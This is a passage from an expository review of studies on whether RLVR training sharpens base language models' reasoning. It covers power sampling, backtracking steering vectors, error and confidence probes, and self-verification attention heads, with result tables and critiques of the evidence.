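Karan and Du mostly used α = 4, which makes an answer that was twice as probable as another 16 times as probable. Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but it adjusts the probabilities one token at a time, regardless of how probable the text that follows each token is.

Suppose one possible answer starts with A and has a probability of 0.4, and three start with B and have a probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the first words, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so it picks B 69 percent of the time. Power sampling squares the probabilities of whole answers, which gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for B, so it picks A 57 percent of the time. In a proof, B might be a common opening that leads to many mediocre attempts, and A a less common one that leads to a single convincing argument.

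No program can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate power sampling with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program starts with a draft, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. If the rewrites come from the base model at its normal temperature, the program accepts the new version with probability

min(1, (p(new) / p(old))^(α−1))

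A more probable version always replaces the old one. With α = 4, a version half as probable as the old one replaces it one time in eight. Karan and Du in fact draw the rewrites at a lower temperature, which makes the formula longer. They extend the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and attempt ten rewrites after each block, which uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval is the set of programming problems released with Codex, and GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

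| Method | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO on MATH problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on two of the tests and beat it on programming, which the GRPO model had not been trained on. On MATH-500, power sampling also kept up with the base model at large k, where the GRPO model fell behind.

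The comparison makes power sampling look better than it is, though. Lowering the temperature alone achieves two thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH-500, so much of the improvement comes from avoiding improbable tokens. GRPO also lengthened the answers only slightly, from an average of 600 tokens to 671, so this model didn't learn to write the long traces full of checks and second attempts that made R1-Zero famous.

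Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling on longer and harder problems. With Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling scored 9.6 percent on AIME 2024 and 13.8 percent on AIME 2025. Always taking the most probable token gave 16.7 and 13.3 percent, and the trained model scored about 23 percent on both. The 8-billion-parameter base model did slightly worse with power sampling than with ordinary sampling. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18 to 27 percent of the gain from training. This is partly because they used a stronger baseline than Karan and Du did, sampling at a temperature of 0.6.

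The failure on AIME could have two causes. First, favouring probable text may be the wrong aim for long answers. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent, and loops are highly probable text because each repetition makes the next easier to predict. Second, the program may not have run long enough to reach its target distribution. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that the standard method wastes most of its rewrites because it picks positions at random, although only a few clusters of uncertain tokens matter. Zhang and colleagues also kept Karan and Du's 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block while raising the length limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens. If the blocks grew in proportion, each had 512 tokens instead of 192, and Karan and Du warn that larger blocks need more rewrites. The result is therefore evidence against power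 sampling as a practical substitute for RLVR, but less clear evidence against the idea that RLVR sharpens the base model.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to find the tenth of positions where RLVR had changed the probabilities most, using only information from the base model, such as its uncertainty about the next token. The classifier ranked a randomly chosen position from this tenth above one from the rest 97 to 98 percent of the time. The base model's uncertainty therefore shows where the important choices are. Yet power sampling restricted to those positions still scored only 9.8 percent on the 120 problems. The base model seems to lack the right choice at these points, though it might have the necessary information internally and not use it.

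### A direction that works only after training

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in space, and the difference between two points as a direction. A steering vector is a direction they add to the activations while the model is writing, to make some behaviour more or less likely. This can show that the direction affects behaviour. A probe tries to read information from the activations without changing them, so a successful probe shows only that the information is there.

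Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, made a steering vector for backtracking. They collected traces from a reasoning model on 300 prompts and had GPT-4o mark the sentences that backtrack. Then they computed

v = (average activations shortly before backtracking) − (average activations overall)

The best results came from tokens about 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence. The vector therefore represents something that precedes the decision to backtrack. Ward and colleagues checked that it doesn't just directly raise the probability of "wait".

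One version of the vector came from the activations of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the other came from those of its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it read the same traces. The two vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Adding either vector to the reasoning model's activations made it produce many more words like "wait", but adding either one to the base model's activations did not have this effect.

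The base model thus already has some kind of signal at the points where a reasoning model is about to backtrack, as the amplification view predicts. But only the reasoning model responds to it by backtracking, so the signal's effect on behaviour is new, or was at least too weak to find in the base model. Neither of the simpler positions fits this very well.

Ward and colleagues counted only the words "wait" and "hmm" in the steering experiments, so they would have missed any backtracking the base model expressed in other words. The direction is also a poor probe for backtracking, because it is active in much of the trace, including many places where the model doesn't backtrack. Ward, Lin and colleagues say in a summary of the work that they are "not really sure" what the direction represents.

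The reasoning model had learned by imitating R1's traces, which is the most important limitation for the dispute about RLVR. The new link between signal and behaviour could therefore come from supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning might not produce it in the same way.

### Learning when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training directly in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used a three-stage procedure to test whether a base model could reason like its trained version if it was given the kind of step to take next.

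1. They train a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to sort the sentences of a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories according to the model's activations.
2. For each category, they train a steering vector that makes the base model continue as the reasoning model would.
3. The base model then solves new problems. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and picks a category, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

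The reasoning model determines which kind of step to take and when, and the base model has to carry it out. The table shows some of the results on MATH-500.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base (%) | Steered (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
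| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill | Imitation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across all models and three sets of problems, steering recovered about 76 percent of the gain for models trained only by reinforcement learning and about 11 percent for those trained to imitate reasoning traces. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation adds new ones. If they are right, Ward and colleagues' failure to make base Llama backtrack is to be expected, because the reasoning model derived from it had learned by imitation.

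The control experiments support part of this conclusion, since they suggest that recovery depends on which kind of step the reasoning model selects. When the program picked the category at random, recovery fell from 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent. With random vectors, the steered model did worse than the unsteered one.

It is less clear that the skills were already in the base model. Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, so the vectors may contain some of what reinforcement learning taught. They argue, plausibly, that a handful of vectors applied to 5 to 12 percent of tokens can't convey the answers. But a vector could add a useful tendency that the base model never shows by itself. Recovery was also only about 50 to 60 percent for the two larger models on MATH-500, so there may be something the vectors don't capture.

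The results also do not isolate the effect of the disputed behaviours. Venhoff and colleagues measured accuracy, and their categories lean towards mathematics, often with separate ones for numerical computation. Much of the recovered gain could come from calculating at the right moment, and little from checking or backtracking.

Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion can be reconciled with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the base model's uncertainty already marks the important positions and that the hard part is choosing the right token. Knowing "when to check" includes knowing to check rather than calculate at a given moment, which is a choice of what to do. Both studies find that a trained model can guide its base model to many more right answers with a small number of interventions, but neither finds that the base model can guide itself.

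### Signals of error and confidence

If the base model's activations already reflect its mistakes, RLVR only needs to strengthen the model's response to them. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked this kind of error signal through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions to grade-school problems, for example by adding 3 to a number. At 13 checkpoints, one every 200 steps, they trained probes to tell from the activations whether a solution contained an error.

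At the step that depends on the altered number, the probe ranked a faulty solution above a sound one about 80 to 84 percent of the time at every checkpoint, with no clear trend. The same method did find a change at the final answer token, where a probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 93 percent. At the reasoning steps, it did hardly better than chance. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes the output but not the representation of errors.

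But their experiment could easily have missed a change. The first checkpoint comes after 200 steps of RLVR, so they have no earlier measurement, and developers had already fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. Training also raised accuracy only from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, so there is little reason to expect a large change inside the model. They take a rise in pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 percent as proof that the model had the knowledge from the start, but that rise amounts to three of 128 problems. A probe may also detect a planted error even if the model never uses that information.

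Kou and colleagues' results with OLMo-3 complement these. During reinforcement learning, "wait" became a much better indicator of whether a step was wrong. If the error signal stays the same while the word follows errors more closely, training must have improved the connection between the two. But the two findings come from different models, and nobody has yet measured both in one training run that includes the base model.

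Low confidence might also trigger backtracking. To find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to confidence, Cheng and colleagues inserted the sentence "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" after each stated answer in the trace, then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. Pushing the activations away from confidence made a word like "wait" 36 to 42 percentage points more likely to come next, and pushing them towards confidence made such a word 22 to 34 points less likely.

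Cheng and colleagues also computed a second direction from the difference between answers that ended the trace and answers that the model went on to reconsider. It changed the probability of "wait" about as much as the confidence direction did but had much less effect on the stated confidence. The two directions are almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. Whatever the confidence direction represents, it therefore affects both how the model rates an answer and whether the model reconsiders it.

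When Cheng and colleagues kept pushing the models towards confidence after an intermediate answer, the models stated about four fewer answers and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. This fits the team's finding that most reconsiderations return to the same answer. Pushing from the start of the trace was riskier, and lowered Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME 2026 from 80.8 to 75.8 percent. When the team waited 5,000 tokens before pushing, accuracy was 79.2 percent. They suggest that too much confidence early on suppresses useful backtracking.

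That explanation fits Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's finding that the first backtrack tends to come earlier in successful traces, but the evidence for it is thin. The contest has 30 problems and each model attempted each one four times, so a difference of five percentage points is six answers out of 120. The R1-distilled model also showed the opposite pattern, with a larger loss when the pushing began late.

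The confidence signal may also depend on the kind of training. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, which had gone through RLVR, it was stronger at answers that ended the trace, but the distilled model showed no such correlation. Cheng and colleagues propose following the direction through training to see whether RLVR strengthens the link, since comparing three finished models with different training histories can't show this. They also caution that a direction that controls backtracking when researchers manipulate it may not play the same role in ordinary use.

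### Removing half of the backtracking

*Backtracking is Decorative* concludes that a signal can drive backtracking without affecting the answer. Removing the signal roughly halved backtracking on mathematical and other problems but left accuracy unchanged.

Removing the signal is a stronger test than banning reflective words, because it targets the decision to backtrack. Under a word ban, the model can still backtrack using other words, but removing the signal presumably makes it backtrack less. According to the study, this decision comes before the interrupting word. That agrees with Ward and colleagues' timing and with the probes in *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, which predict backtracking one segment ahead.

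But an intervention that halves backtracking could leave the few useful cases intact if most backtracking only leads to the same answer again, as Cheng and colleagues' counts suggest. The useful cases might also be the hardest to suppress, because an obvious contradiction could make the model turn back even without the usual signal.

The expected loss is small. In Kang and colleagues' study, everything that models wrote after their first answer added 1.5 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Losing a random half of that benefit would lower accuracy by about 1 or 2 points. With one answer to each of 500 problems and an accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error is 1.8 points. An unchanged score after halving therefore rules out backtracking as the source of most of what these models can do, but backtracking could still make a modest contribution.

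*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* examines a model that doesn't write out its reasoning. Accuracy was 34 percent higher on questions where the model changed its preferred answer than on the others. In 72 percent of cases, the answer it abandoned was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25 percent by chance, and 52 percent of the changes ended on the right answer. Backtracking therefore seems to help even without the word "wait", so evidence that the word has no effect wouldn't show that backtracking has none. However, the accuracy comparison is between different questions, and an early preference that later changes may just be an unfinished calculation.

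There is also direct evidence that some checks depend on specific parts of a model. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Countdown with DeepSeek's method and looked for the components that verify its attempts. Switching off as few as three attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, disabled self-verification. This shows that the model does check results, which is hard to reconcile with the surface-text view. They found similar components in the base model, so these probably weren't new.

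Checking a Countdown attempt only requires comparing a result with a target in the prompt. A few attention heads can do that, but they could hardly judge whether an approach to a proof is failing. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that reinforcement learning adds a gate to the base model's sensor and evaluator. This gate is much harder to isolate, because it is spread over many directions in the activations, and steering along a few of them doesn't reproduce it. How it combines the two signals also depends on the subject of the problem. Since the researchers mapped this circuit in a single model, other models may well backtrack through a different mechanism, even if halving their backtracking also has no effect.
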